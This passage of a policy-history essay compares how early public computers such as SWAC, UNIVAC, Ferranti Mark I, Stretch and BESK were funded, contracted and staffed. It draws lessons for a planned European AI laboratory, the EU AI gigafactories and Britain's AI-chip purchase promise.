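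The trouble began when NBS tested AD-X2, a car battery additive, and found that it did nothing. This angered the manufacturer and the senators who supported him. In March 1953 the new administration asked the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign, though it reinstated him that August after scientists protested. The Secretary of Commerce also suggested that the Defense Department reconsider what it spent at NBS. On 4 April Charles Wilson, the Secretary of Defense, ordered that no research money go to agencies outside his department without special approval.

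A review committee then recommended that NBS give up its weapons work. It praised the mathematicians but questioned whether their institute belonged in the bureau. NIST's *INA Pioneers the Field of Numerical Analysis* mainly blames the Defense Department, which decided that other agencies could no longer manage university projects it paid for. Hestenes and Todd, who both worked with the institute, also point to loyalty investigations that had damaged morale and complaints from small computer firms that the institute was undercutting them. Nobody in these accounts thought the research itself was poor.

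NBS could not simply pay for the work itself. NIST's *The Crucial Decade* reports that the review committee asked Congress for much more direct funding, and Congress refused. Even after the weapons divisions had left, NBS received more than three times as much money from other agencies as Congress itself appropriated, and one congressman complained about the House's resulting "lack of control". The outside money had let the laboratory grow quickly, but it had also made the members of Congress who could have replaced it suspicious.

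On 30 June 1954 NBS handed the institute to UCLA. The university took over the researchers, SWAC and the library, so the institute did not close outright. But UCLA could not take every section, and SWAC's engineers had already resigned the previous November. The institute was very influential. It had helped to found numerical analysis, the study of how to get reliable answers from a computer, and its former members spread the subject through American universities. Its patron, the Office of Naval Research, was patient, wanted good mathematics and had no single urgent problem to solve. It kept funding the researchers' mathematics after the administrative arrangement collapsed.

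CSIRAC had neither an urgent user nor a patron of that kind. Australia's Radiophysics Laboratory had built it largely as an extension of its own research, but the laboratory's leaders came to care more about radio astronomy and rainmaking, and in the mid-1950s they stopped developing computers. The machine went to the University of Melbourne in 1955, started running again the next year, and served scientists and engineers until 1964. Its use there shows that the machine had potential users all along, but they weren't the people who decided the laboratory's budget.

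At Toronto, the users ended the project. Canada's research council and defence scientists had supported a university team that had a small pilot machine, UTEC, working by 1951. The team wanted to build a full-sized computer next. Then a Ferranti machine intended for a British government customer became available at a reduced price, and the Canadian sponsors, including atomic scientists who wanted to start calculating as soon as possible, chose to buy it. It arrived in 1952. Canada got a computing service years earlier than it otherwise might have, but gave up a local design that it might have developed into an industry. A sponsor that urgently needs results will favour whoever can supply them soonest, even over the team it has been funding. The same impatience had helped NBS in 1948, when industry was late.

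### Britain's exascale computer

Britain has recently started, dropped and partly revived a large public computer. In March 2023 the Conservative government announced £900 million for an AI research resource and an exascale supercomputer, one able to do a billion billion calculations a second. It chose Edinburgh for the supercomputer, which was to cost £800 million. Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, point out that it was never clear where all the money would come from. In early August 2024, about a month after taking office, the Labour government shelved the plan as unfunded. Edinburgh University had already spent a reported £31 million on a building for the supercomputer.

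In June 2025 the same government promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026) lists that sum alongside a separate £750 million for an AI supercomputer due in 2030. It describes the Edinburgh machine as the successor to ARCHER2, the existing national service, and does not mention the exascale plan. In cost and location, the new machine is close to a replacement for the exascale one. The interruption lasted about ten months, but more than two years passed between the first announcement and the new promise of roughly the same size.

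The exascale computer had many potential users. One was Peter Coveney, who simulates blood flow through the body, so he had an interest in the outcome as well as expertise. But no ministry had work that would stop without the machine. The Meteorological Office, which has daily deadlines, has had its own computers since 1959 and already had a separate contract for the next one. The cancellation disappointed many scientists a little later in their careers, but it didn't prevent any minister from delivering something promised for the following spring.

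Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine, survived the same change of government. It cost about £225 million, and a first phase of 168 chips, about three per cent of today's total, was running by spring 2024. The British government's AI Security Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced models, has since used it for some of its research. The small first phase, lower price and user inside government would all have made Isambard-AI harder to cancel. But we can't confidently credit its survival to any one of them, because AI was also politically popular and most of the contracts were already in place.

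Coveney and Highfield want a national computing plan that lasts for decades and that ministers can't change on a whim. That would be good for research, but no British government can bind the next one. Tying the new Edinburgh machine to ARCHER2 may protect it better than a plan would, because scientists already depend on ARCHER2 and would notice a gap in service.

### Who needs EFAI?

The reports on EFAI name its governments and its private money, but not anyone who needs a particular result by a particular date. That is normal for a research laboratory, but it makes EFAI look more like the exascale plan or CSIRAC than like SEAC.

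Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked at Microsoft, thinks the problem affects public computing generally. In informal notes, he argues that governments will never catch up with the AI industry because paying customers push harder than public researchers. If a national supercomputer is late, some scientists wait six to twelve months for a bigger simulation, whereas in industry a few months can decide who makes a fortune. He is right about most research users, but Dantzig and Valley worked for the government and were also unwilling to wait. How hard users push depends on how much they would lose from a delay, and some public users would lose a great deal.

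EFAI's private partners are the most obvious sponsors because they are to supply most of its cash. If they want new companies to invest in, they may push for early results, but they can also move their money if a better opportunity appears, as Toronto's sponsors did. Public administrations have a more lasting interest. Since Anthropic's withdrawals in June 2026, a hospital system or tax office has had good reason to want a model that nobody abroad can switch off. But it would want one soon, which would push EFAI towards copying known methods and away from the untried designs it is supposed to study.

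Defence ministries could pay for more ambitious work, as the Air Force did with Whirlwind. But they would probably restrict who may see it, which is awkward for a laboratory that seven countries are founding on a promise of openness.

A weather service might suit EFAI's research better. If the laboratory does build models of the physical world, forecasters could check the models' predictions against the real weather every day. They already use AI models, so they know what a better one would be worth. But progress in forecasting might be weak evidence of how well the same design would work for other uses, and a weather service alone could hardly justify a €1 billion laboratory.

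EFAI could also do without an urgent user, as the mathematicians in Los Angeles did, if it had a patron like the Office of Naval Research. The seven governments would have to value the research for its own sake and keep funding it when it moved or changed its name, which few politicians would do after promising to win a race.

SWAC's funding suggests a compromise. The Air Force paid for the machine and got a computing service, but agreed to reserve a minimum amount of time for the mathematicians' own research. It also paid in advance. Curtiss explained in a 1951 article, which Hestenes and Todd reprint, that a computing service cannot run on fees that government customers pay long after the work is done. EFAI could offer one public user a modest first model on similar terms, with a delivery date, payment in advance and a fixed limit on the project's share of the computers. A training run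 the size of DeepSeek-V3's would take less than three per cent of EFAI's reported yearly allowance. Even if failed attempts and experiments made the real figure five times higher, the researchers would still have more than 85 per cent of the allowance for their own work.

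## Contracting with industry

NBS built SEAC because the UNIVAC was late, a delay caused partly by how the government had bought it. In 1946 nobody had made a stored-program computer work, so nobody could write an exact specification for one. The type of contract therefore determined who would pay if the builder's guesses were wrong.

A state could build a computer in its own laboratory and carry the whole risk. If it hired a firm at a fixed price, the firm had to cover any overrun, but if it agreed to pay the firm's costs, the state covered the overrun. The state could also promise to buy a machine that reached a stated performance, or develop a design itself and let a company sell the result.

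| Way of buying | Example | Money | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in a state laboratory | SWAC, at NBS | Part of $330,000 from the Air Force | July 1950, 21 months after approval |
| Fix a price | UNIVAC, for the Census Bureau | $300,000 agreed, close to $1 million spent | March 1951, 54 months after the contract |
| Pay the costs | Ferranti Mark I, for Manchester University | An estimated £35,000 a year for five years | February 1951, 27 months after the contract |
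| Promise to buy at a stated performance | Stretch, for Los Alamos | $3.5 million agreed, over $25 million spent on development | April 1961, 53 months after the contract |
| Fund a design and let a firm sell it | DEUCE, from NPL and English Electric | £10,000 as a first grant for NPL's pilot | 1955, five years after the pilot first ran |

The categories overlap. Stretch also had a fixed price, and the Ferranti contract set a yearly estimate, so it was not strictly a promise to pay costs, though it seems to have worked like one. ENIAC is a purer case of paying costs, and the value of its contract grew about eightfold.

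### The UNIVAC's fixed price

The Census Bureau was not allowed to contract for equipment that did not yet exist, so Eckert and Mauchly, who had left their university that spring, negotiated with NBS instead. EBSCO's *UNIVAC I Becomes the First Commercial Electronic Computer* dates the contract to 25 September 1946 and gives a fixed fee of $300,000. Eckert and Mauchly expected development to cost about $400,000 and counted on later customers to make up the loss on the first machine.

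A design study that should have taken six months took about a year, and Eckert and Mauchly's company began building only in 1948, according to the Census Bureau's *UNIVAC I*. The company was soon so short of cash that it agreed to build a smaller computer, BINAC, for Northrop Aircraft, which gave the same few engineers a second machine to finish. Its main investor died in a plane crash in October 1949, and a few months later Eckert and Mauchly sold the company to Remington Rand.

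Remington Rand's lawyers then tried and failed to get more money from the government. Under threat of legal action, the company finished the UNIVAC at the original price, and the Census Bureau accepted the machine on 31 March 1951. The Centre for Computing History's *J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly* puts the final cost close to $1 million. USAD's *2023–2024 Social Science Resource Guide* (2023), a study guide for American schools, gives a cost of $900,000 and a price of $270,000. On either set of figures, the builders lost more than twice what the government paid them.

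The government appears to have got a bargain, but it also had to pay for SEAC while it waited for the UNIVAC, which arrived too late for most of the 1950 census. USAD argues that a fixed price suits products whose costs are well known, and that the government should have reimbursed the company's costs for something so new. That would have kept the company solvent for longer, but it would also have exposed NBS to the kind of cost growth the Army had accepted with ENIAC in wartime. A statistical agency in peacetime could hardly have found another $700,000. NBS might have done better to pay for the research in stages and agree on a price once a small version worked.

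### Ordering a machine that already worked

Britain did roughly this in 1948, though more by luck than by policy. In October, Patrick Blackett, a Manchester physicist who advised the government, arranged for its chief scientist, Sir Ben Lockspeiser, to see the university's prototype. The demonstration went well, and within days Lockspeiser had started a contract for Ferranti to build a production version "to Professor Williams' specification". *Early British Computers* calls this a record for administrative speed and brevity.

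At £35,000 a year, the five-year estimate comes to £175,000. Ferranti delivered the first machine in February 1951, a few weeks before the Census Bureau accepted its UNIVAC, although the British contract had begun two years after the American one. The ministry had left the specification to an engineer whose computer memory already worked and who kept improving the university's own machine until October 1949. Ferranti then copied that machine in all but details, whereas Eckert and Mauchly had to invent theirs after agreeing the price.

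The order also started a business for Ferranti, which delivered nine Mark I and improved Mark I Star machines between 1951 and 1957. But the first machine had far more capacity than Manchester University needed, so the university looked for outside users. Few people in Britain expected a large market. In September 1951 Douglas Hartree, who had been on the committee that approved ACE, told a Ferranti salesman that Britain already had computers in Cambridge, Manchester and Teddington, and that he supposed there ought to be one in Scotland too, "but that's about all".

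English Electric's DEUCE also came from a machine that already worked. After the Post Office failed to build ACE, the company lent staff to NPL to help finish the pilot, then re-engineered it for sale. Deliveries began in 1955, and NPL received one of the early machines that March. The state had paid for the research, and the company took over a design that customers had been using for three years.

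Turning the Pilot ACE into a commercial product, the DEUCE, was cheap but slow. Almost five years passed between the pilot's first program and the first DEUCE, while Ferranti needed 27 months from contract to delivery. NPL spent nearly two of those five years getting the pilot into steady service. Lockspeiser had ordered a production machine from Ferranti in 1948, but nobody placed a similar order for a machine based on the pilot in 1950. A laboratory that hopes a partner will sell its design should probably arrange the first order as soon as the pilot runs, even if the machine is only for the laboratory's own use.

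### The National Research Development Corporation

In July 1949 the British government set up the National Research Development Corporation (NRDC) to bring publicly funded inventions into use. It took over the Manchester computer patents, saw how large the American market might become, and tried to organise British industry to compete. On 14 December 1949 it convened a panel of all the major electronics and punched-card companies. They told the NRDC that each could develop computers as well as IBM could. The NRDC replied that the punched-card firms had too few electronic engineers. The companies would let the NRDC coordinate but not lead, and the panel never met again.

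The NRDC had more success with one firm at a time. Elliott Brothers, a London instrument maker, had been developing computer circuits for a naval gunnery system. In September 1950 the NRDC paid Elliott to study whether the circuits would suit general-purpose computers. Elliott reported in January 1952, and that April the NRDC ordered a small prototype, the Elliott 401, which was completed a year later. Its plug-in circuit packages led to Elliott's successful 400 series and influenced Ferranti's Pegasus, which the NRDC also supported. The NRDC had spent little by the end of the study and could have stopped there, and Elliott did not have to pay for the research out of future sales.

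The NRDC's patent policy roughly paid for itself. By 1956 the NRDC had spent just over £100,000 on patents covering 201 inventions, 81 of them from Manchester University. IBM alone had paid £125,712 to use certain Manchester patents. About £27,000 of that went to the university, and the rest nearly covered the NRDC's spending on all 201 inventions.

The same figures show how little patents could do for a national industry. At the exchange rate of the time, IBM's payments came to about $352,000. *US vs IBM Exhibit 14971 part 1* (1980), a company history from the government's antitrust case against IBM, gives the firm's American computing revenue for 1957 as $353 million. Britain had licensed its best memory device to its strongest competitor for about a thousandth of that year's revenue. Refusing a licence would probably not have helped for long, since magnetic core memory replaced the Williams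 tube within a few years.

In 1956 the NRDC tried to start a British project to match the fastest American computers, but it again failed to coordinate the effort. Its advisers could not agree on who should design the machine. Tom Kilburn's team at Manchester went ahead anyway, partly with money the university had earned by selling time on its Mark I. Ferranti joined at the end of 1958. When the resulting computer, Atlas, opened in December 1962, many people considered it the most powerful in the world.

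By 1960 British organisations had about 220 commercially made computers, and nine British companies had built 90 per cent of them. Ten years later there were about 6,500, and only about half were British. The NRDC bears little of the blame for this fall in the British share. It could pay for prototypes and patents but, unlike American agencies, it could not buy computers in quantity.

### Two supercomputers for the weapons laboratories

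The largest American buyers wanted machines well beyond anything on sale. In September 1955 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ordered a computer called LARC from Remington Rand, which had just merged into Sperry Rand. Los Alamos asked companies for proposals the following January and chose IBM, which aimed to build a machine at least 100 times as fast as existing ones. The contract for IBM's machine, Stretch, followed in November 1956.

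IBM knew it would lose money on the first Stretch. Los Alamos would pay $3.5 million, but IBM expected to spend $15 million on engineering and another $4.5 million on building the machine. Senior managers objected. Cuthbert Hurd, who ran the negotiations, testified that he had persuaded them by pointing out that LARC's price was $3.5 million and that a sister laboratory was unlikely to pay much more. He also thought IBM could sell 20 to 30 machines. Ralph Palmer, an IBM engineering manager, later gave another reason, quoted in the Computer History Museum's *Timeline of the IBM Stretch/Harvest Era (1956-1961)*. IBM had fallen behind in circuits, and he said the project was meant to "force IBM by commitment into a lead position".

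Both machines were late. Hagley Library's *Sperry Rand Corporation, Univac Division records* says that LARC ran 27 months behind schedule and lost the company $19 million, and that only two were sold. It dates completion to 1961, but Charles Cole's account, *The Remington Rand Univac LARC*, says the machine arrived at Livermore in March 1960, and the Computer History Museum dates its installation to that May. Counting back 27 months from spring 1960 gives a promised date around the start of 1958, less than two and a half years after the contract. That was very optimistic for a machine that needed a new building.

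IBM shipped Stretch to Los Alamos in April 1961, 11 months late. Its engineers had designed the system before they knew how well the new transistors would perform. The transistors performed worse than expected, so the engineers had to make the rest of the machine more complicated to compensate. IBM had by then offered Stretch to other customers for $13.5 million. Tests early in 1961 suggested that it was only four or five times as fast as IBM's 7090, but the contract with Livermore called for eight times. IBM cut the price to $7.78 million and delivered seven machines, plus a special version for the National Security Agency. One estimate in the trial exhibit puts IBM's loss at $40.7 million.

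Yet IBM gained a great deal from the work. The 7090 used Stretch's circuits, and the Air Force received four of them in late 1959, well over a year before Los Alamos got its Stretch. IBM had built the first 7090s largely from parts it was collecting for Stretch and had moved some of the engineers to the 7090, which may have contributed to the delay at Los Alamos. Stretch also introduced features that IBM used in System/360, the family of computers that dominated the market from 1964, including the eight-bit byte. IBM's American computing revenue reached $1.24 billion in 1963, so even the highest loss estimate was only about three per cent of that year's revenue. The exhibit favours IBM, but one of its more enthusiastic witnesses, Joseph Smagorinsky, was a customer who directed a government weather research laboratory. He called IBM's claim to have lost money on Stretch "a downright lie" once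 one counted the benefits to its other products.

Sperry Rand gained less from similar work. Hagley Library reports that Sperry Rand's engineers believed LARC had helped them build a much more powerful UNIVAC III. But in 1961 Eckert, a senior engineer there, complained that the company was developing three large computers at once, with new circuits "all uselessly different from LARC". He blamed a needless redesign of LARC's circuits for three months of the UNIVAC III's delay. A government contract can pay a firm to learn, but whether this helps create an industry depends on how the firm uses what it has learned.

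The weapons laboratories got very good value from these two fixed-price contracts, and the companies survived them. The same kind of contract had nearly bankrupted Eckert and Mauchly, because they had no income from other products while they finished the machine. A state that buys at a fixed price below cost is in effect asking the firm to subsidize it, so it needs to know that the firm can afford to do so and has a reason to.

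Such buyers can bring about only so much. *The Influence of the Los Alamos and Livermore National Laboratories* finds that the two laboratories did much to shape what people mean by a supercomputer but had surprisingly little influence on specific designs. It also finds that weapons calculations led them to favour machines that developed existing designs over radically different ones. Customers with a heavy workload usually want the next machine to run the programs they already have.

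### Sweden builds because it cannot buy

Sweden set out to buy an American computer after the war. By 1948 American export licences had become hard to get, and the newly founded Swedish Board of Computer Machinery decided to build its own. Its engineers, several of whom had studied computers in the United States, first made a relay calculator, BARK, which they finished in 1950. They then built the electronic BESK, their copy of the IAS machine. BESK ran in 1953 and was briefly among the fastest computers in the world.

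The export controls therefore helped Sweden at first. They pushed it to acquire skills that it might not have gained by buying a computer, and the Swedish Air Force was receiving computed weather forecasts from BESK within a year.

Sweden had built BESK because it could not import computers, but American machines were freely available by the late 1950s. Swedish firms that had copied BESK, such as the office-machine maker Facit and the aircraft maker Saab, then had to compete with IBM's prices, sales force and range of programs, and customers had little reason to prefer a Swedish computer. IBM eventually installed at least 10,000 of its 1401 model, and no Swedish firm could spread its development costs over nearly as many machines. Facit gave up making computers in the 1960s. Saab lasted longer with the support of military and government customers, but its computer business passed to Ericsson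 in 1981.

### Europe's gigafactory call

On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories. According to Stan, Brussels and the member states would put in about €10 billion and private investors €20 billion, but only about €1 billion of the total was committed at the launch. Even if all of that was public money, it covered only about a tenth of the public share. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the date for the centres to be running.

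The budget is tight but not absurd. Each gigafactory would have at least 100,000 chips. For seven gigafactories with 700,000 chips in total, €30 billion works out at about €43,000 a chip, including buildings and power. Isambard-AI cost somewhat more, at about £41,000 a chip. The gigafactories would save money through their size, but newer chips cost more.

The scheme's finances most resemble those of the UNIVAC contract. NBS paid about 30 per cent of what the first UNIVAC cost, and the builders hoped that later customers would cover the rest. Europe plans to pay about a third of the cost of the gigafactories and hopes that private investors will see enough future business to pay the remainder. Eckert and Mauchly discovered the true cost after they had signed, whereas gigafactory investors know about the shortfall in advance and can decline to bid, which would leave Europe without a gigafactory.

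The technical risk is also much smaller than it was in 1946, because buyers can see AI chips working before ordering 100,000 of them. Demand is uncertain, however, because the operators must find customers for all that capacity while competing with American cloud companies. A government could reduce this risk by placing the first order, as Lockspeiser did. EFAI's reported 100 million GPU-hours a year would take up about 11 per cent of one gigafactory, which could supply 876 million GPU-hours if every chip ran all year. A bidder could show a firm order of that size to its bank.

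Such an order would also specify what the public receives for its €10 billion. The Census Bureau owned its UNIVAC, but if the public pays for a third of a gigafactory and the contract does not cover access, researchers could have to rent time on it at market prices. EFAI should not depend on the gigafactories in its first year, since it plans to open about a year before they do.

### Promising to buy chips

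Filling the gigafactories with American chips would give Europe computing capacity without a chip industry of its own. Britain is trying to encourage a domestic chip industry by promising in advance to buy its products. In November 2025 the government offered to be the "first customer" for AI chips from young British firms, with up to £100 million, and the promise is now £150 million. The government would pay once the chips exist and meet an agreed standard. The promise is meant to give investors confidence that a new chip will have at least one buyer.

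The Stretch contract is the closest precedent, because IBM also had to develop the machine before the customer knew how fast it would be, and lost income when its speed fell short. But IBM could absorb a loss of tens of millions of dollars. A new chip company, like Eckert and Mauchly's, may run out of money before it has anything to deliver. Graphcore, the best-known British designer of AI chips, raised about $700 million from investors before the Japanese group SoftBank bought it in 2024. A promise worth about $200 million would have covered less than a third of that, and the government would have paid nothing until the chips worked.

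The NRDC's handling of the Elliott 401 suggests an improvement. Britain could pay a few firms for design studies, then pay the best for a prototype, and keep the purchase promise for whatever works. The government would lose some money on failures, but it would be less likely to lose a good design because its makers went bankrupt.

Software is a harder problem now than it was for Ferranti. Customers in 1951 had no programs to abandon, so switching to a new kind of computer took little effort. By 1960 they had programs they wanted to keep, and the Computer History Museum attributes the 7090's success partly to its running programs written for earlier IBM machines. AI developers have spent years writing and tuning software for chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market. A British chip would have to run that software with little change, or be so much cheaper that rewriting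 it was worthwhile. The purchase promise should therefore require chips to be tested on the programs that public laboratories use, as well as for speed.

Britain's promise of £150 million is also small. At Isambard-AI's cost per chip, it would pay for a machine with about 3,600 chips. If Europe reserved one per cent of the gigafactories for chips designed in Europe, the orders would come to 7,000 chips and about €300 million, well above the British promise. Bidders would resist, because part of their centre would sit idle if the chips failed, so the public side would probably have to cover that loss.

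If the United States ever restricted chip exports to Europe, the shortage would give European designers customers who currently have no reason to try them. But Europe could not start from nothing after an embargo and catch up in five years, as Sweden did. Swedish engineers could build BESK in a few years because they could obtain valves and the other parts they needed, and they had studied the design in America. The most advanced AI chips come from a few factories, mainly in Taiwan, and even a chip designed in Britain would probably have to be made there. If the restrictions later ended, European chip makers would face the same competition that drove Facit out of computers, unless governments kept buying from them when better American chips were on sale again.

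## Hiring and keeping staff

Facit could sell copies of BESK because it had hired the people who built the original. In early 1956 it took 18 engineers from Sweden's state computing board, which never built a successor. Public laboratories in other countries also lost computer staff to companies. Low pay played a part in several of these departures, but people also left over patents, rank, blocked work and the lack of a good computer. A laboratory that responds to all of these complaints with higher salaries will probably spend a lot of money and still lose people.

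### Patents at the University of Pennsylvania

The University of Pennsylvania generally barred its staff from taking out private patents on university research. The Army funded ENIAC, so it was unclear whether the rule applied. According to the university's *Out On Their Own, 1946-1951*, Harold Pender, dean of its Moore School of Electrical Engineering, made a special allowance for Eckert and Mauchly.

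In 1946 Irven Travis, a colleague of J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, tried to reorganise the Moore School's accounts and procedures. SNAC's *Sperry Rand Corporation* reports that Harold Pender, the dean, then wrote to the two men, requiring them to release the patent rights on all their university work and to put the university's interests ahead of their own commercial ones. They refused and resigned in March. *J. Presper Eckert's resignation letter from the Moore School* (1946) dwells on his disagreement with Travis over the rights to ENIAC and EDVAC, which Eckert regarded as part of his compensation.

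If Eckert was right about that, the university was cutting his pay after he had done the work. It had a reasonable case for a stricter rule, since many people had contributed to the EDVAC design and the public had paid for it. But Pender chose a bad time to impose one. ENIAC was finished, EDVAC existed mostly on paper, and he was asking for signatures from the two engineers who best understood how to build it.

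The dispute was only one reason EDVAC struggled. Herman Goldstine, the Army's liaison officer on ENIAC, and Arthur Burks, one of its designers, joined von Neumann in Princeton the same year, so the university would have lost experienced people anyway. Eckert and Mauchly went on to build the UNIVAC, but they lost the rights they had resigned over when a court overturned the ENIAC patent in 1973. The ruling was based partly on Mauchly's 1941 visit to John Atanasoff, who had built an electronic adder in Iowa.

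### A company for the Navy's codebreakers

In mid-1945 the US Navy offered permanent civil service posts to the engineers and mathematicians who had built its codebreaking machines. *Military Roots* reports that they turned the offer down. Some wanted to go back to universities or their old companies, while others liked the work but did not like the Navy as an employer. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *John E. Parker*, three reserve officers, Howard Engstrom, William Norris and Ralph Meader, wanted to continue the work in a company of their own.

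Their commander, Captain Joseph Wenger, was cautiously in favour. The VIP Club (2024), an association of retired computer engineers in Minnesota, explains that he and other senior officers saw a way to keep the group together, even if outside government. The work was secret, so the founders could not tell investors what the company would make, and seventeen companies declined. Lindley (2024), in *NAC became ERA*, says that the Navy even approached the Rockefeller Foundation.

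John Parker finally agreed to back the founders of Engineering Research Associates (ERA). He owned a glider factory in St Paul, Minnesota, and had lost his market when the war ended. Parker remembered Admiral Chester Nimitz, the head of the Navy, telling him only that the job "may be more important in peacetime than it is in wartime". The founders asked for half the company, enough money to run it and a promise that Parker would not direct their research. In return, they would commit to staying together for three years. ERA issued 200,000 shares at ten cents each, a price its engineers could afford.

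At that price the shares raised only $20,000. The VIP Club says Parker put in $20,000 and arranged a $200,000 line of credit, so the company depended much more on borrowing than on its shareholders. It also depended on the Navy bending its rules. ERA was too new to qualify for a large government contract, so the Navy gave the work to Parker's glider company, which passed it on to ERA.

All 51 members of ERA's founding technical group came from naval units, 40 of them from the codebreaking unit in Washington. They were no longer Navy employees but still worked on its problems, and the Navy received its Atlas computer in December 1950. *Military Roots* estimates that ERA built 80 per cent, by value, of the computers sold in the United States through 1952. Remington Rand bought the company that year. The Computer History Museum's *Engineering Research Associates (ERA)* notes that Norris and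 others later left to form Control Data, and Yang lists one of that firm's machines as the American weather service's main computer in 1968.

This worked very well for the Navy, but other sponsors could not easily copy it. The Navy was ready to buy secret machines from the new company for years, so the engineers could leave government and continue the same work. It also gave contracts without competition to a firm run by its own former officers, which worried some officials even then. A research laboratory with no continuing need for a product could help its staff start a company and then have nothing to order from it.

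### The Swedish engineers who went to Facit

Facit hired Erik Stemme, BESK's chief designer, and let him choose his colleagues. Working from Facit's archive, Petersson found in *Private and Public Interests in the Development of the Early Swedish Computer* (2008) that the company offered considerably higher salaries than the state could, but he thinks the engineers' discontent probably mattered more. They had finished BESK and had no prospect of building a better computer. The government would not pay for further development on a scale they found acceptable, and every technical or financial decision had to pass through a slow bureaucracy. Turing had been in a similar position when he left NPL, though his machine had not been built.

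Facit knew about the discontent partly through Edy Velander, an engineer who had helped set up the state board and served on it. Facit gave Velander a seat on its own board of directors at about the time it hired Stemme's group. Because the government was one of its largest customers, the company also told the finance minister, Gunnar Sträng, about its plans, and he approved.

The computing board found out on 24 January 1956. *Maktens maskiner* (Kaijser, Sjöblom and colleagues, 2024) reports that its chairman resigned in protest and that it could not find engineers of the same quality. The book's account of what followed, however, suggests that the board kept functioning. BESK went on running, and 75 organisations used it between January 1955 and June 1958, with the aircraft maker Saab taking 44 per cent of the paid hours. In the second half of 1958 the board gave four special courses to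 157 civil servants. By 1962 it had trained about 1,200 people, many of whom later ran computing in their own organisations.

The board's mathematicians had a lasting influence too. One of them, Germund Dahlquist, became Sweden's first professor of numerical analysis in 1963, and others with experience at the board took up chairs around the country. The government closed the board in July 1963 and moved the remaining staff to its agency for administrative efficiency.

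Facit was only partly to blame for the closure. In October 1955, three months before the board heard the news, Sträng had appointed a committee to study how government offices should use computers. Twelve new computers entered service in Sweden in 1956 and 1957, and officials increasingly wanted to buy machines for office work. The engineers were right that the state was losing interest in designing computers, and their departure made the policy much harder to change.

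Facit did not keep the engineers it hired from the state for long either. It built nine copies of BESK according to Kaijser and colleagues, or eleven according to Petersson. Sweden's signals intelligence agency bought one in 1962, so the state was buying a machine that its own former employees had designed. Higher salaries had brought the engineers to Facit, but after American competition drove the company out of large computers, they had none to design. Stemme and most of his group left one by one for universities, government bodies and other companies.

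### From Lincoln Laboratory to Digital Equipment Corporation

Ken Olsen and Harlan Anderson left MIT's Lincoln Laboratory in 1957 without a major quarrel. Olsen had built a computer to test Whirlwind's new magnetic memory, and then worked on the TX-0, an early computer that used transistors instead of valves. The laboratory existed to solve military problems and had no product to sell, but Olsen and Anderson thought that engineers and scientists would buy small, fast machines they could operate themselves.

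American Research and Development, an early venture capital firm, gave the founders of Digital Equipment Corporation $70,000 for 70 per cent of the company. They first sold circuit modules much like the ones they had used at their MIT laboratory, which gave them some income before they attempted a computer. Their first computer, the PDP-1, followed in 1960 and drew heavily on the laboratory's designs. By the late 1980s Digital was the second-largest computer company in the world.

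Lincoln Laboratory hardly suffered from the departure. Its larger transistor computer, the TX-2, was running by 1958, and researchers used it for some of the first interactive graphics. The laboratory still had a large staff, steady Air Force funding and people who knew the design. The departure was close to ideal for the American government, which had paid for the training and research. It kept a working laboratory, and its other agencies could soon buy the resulting products.

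### Japan's weather modellers

Shigekata Syono, a professor at Tokyo University, built one of the strongest groups in computer weather forecasting outside the United States. He had very little money. Yang describes graduate students supporting themselves by tutoring part-time, and says the group's largest sponsor was a newspaper, which gave it a grant in 1954. The group ran its calculations on a relay machine much slower than the electronic computers in America. The Japan Meteorological Agency kept its first electronic computer for eight years, and it was hiring few people.

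Almost a dozen of Syono's students emigrated to the United States during the 1950s and early 1960s. Yang attributes this to the lack of posts in Japan and to an American immigration policy that welcomed foreign scientists. Better computers must have attracted them too, but their effect is hard to separate from that of jobs, because American institutions with computers usually had jobs as well.

One of the emigrants, Syukuro Manabe, joined Joseph Smagorinsky's government research group in 1958, where he could use some of the fastest computers available. He developed early climate models there and shared the 2021 Nobel Prize in Physics. His move benefited science as a whole more than it benefited Japan, but people who had stayed or come back still got Japan's daily forecasts running in 1959. One of them, Kanzaburo Gambo, had spent two years in Princeton and returned in 1954 to start a monthly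 seminar with the agency's researchers.

Sweden showed that a small country could also attract people. It created a professorship for Carl-Gustaf Rossby, who had spent about twenty years in the United States, and he brought foreign colleagues to Stockholm as visitors. According to Kaijser and colleagues, the American Air Force and Navy paid for a good part of his group. In 1947 Sweden had also sent five young engineers and mathematicians, including Stemme, to Harvard and Princeton, and Stemme came home to design the BESK computer. Both schemes cost little compared with BESK. The professorship gave Rossby the permanent post he needed. Stemme needed a machine to build, and Sweden lost his group when it stopped offering one.

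### Rank in the British civil service

In *Programmed Inequality* (2017), the historian Mar Hicks shows that women did much of the British government's early computer work, in low grades reserved for machine operators. The government did not want to promote these women, and the civil service left their grades out when it phased in equal pay between 1955 and 1961. Officials reasoned that too few men worked in these grades to provide a male wage for the women's pay to match.

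Ministries later came to see computers as tools of management and began giving the better jobs to men from higher grades. Hicks describes one experienced woman who in 1959 trained two men with no knowledge of computers. The men then became her superiors. Many of the new recruits left because they had joined to become managers and saw technical work as a diversion. The government ended up short of staff after passing over people who could already do the job.

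Hicks argues that this shortage helped bring down the British computer industry. Ministries wanted a few very large computers that a small, trusted staff could run. In 1968 the government backed a merger that created one big company, ICL, to supply them, but customers elsewhere were turning to smaller machines.

Staffing probably does not explain much of the decline. American employers also discriminated against women, yet their industry dominated the world. IBM had a larger home market and bigger government orders. Ministers also had other motives for the merger, particularly the hope that one large firm could compete with IBM. Hicks's evidence that the government wasted trained staff is very convincing, but the evidence on how far this changed what British companies could sell is much less so.

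Stephanie Shirley, who had worked at the Post Office research station where Colossus was built, founded a software company in 1962 and hired mainly women who had left their jobs to raise children. They worked from home, and the company eventually employed thousands of people. Any employer willing to change its working hours and job grades could have hired these programmers.

### When a departure stops the work

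These cases do not support the idea that every departure is a loss, even for the laboratory concerned.

| Laboratory | Who left | State of its machine | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | ENIAC's two chief designers, 1946 | ENIAC working, EDVAC unbuilt | EDVAC ran years late and never fully to plan |
| US Navy codebreaking units | ERA's founding group of 51, from 1946 | Wartime machines working | Continued under contract |
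| Swedish computing board | 18 engineers, 1956 | BESK working for two years | Computing service continued, design ended |
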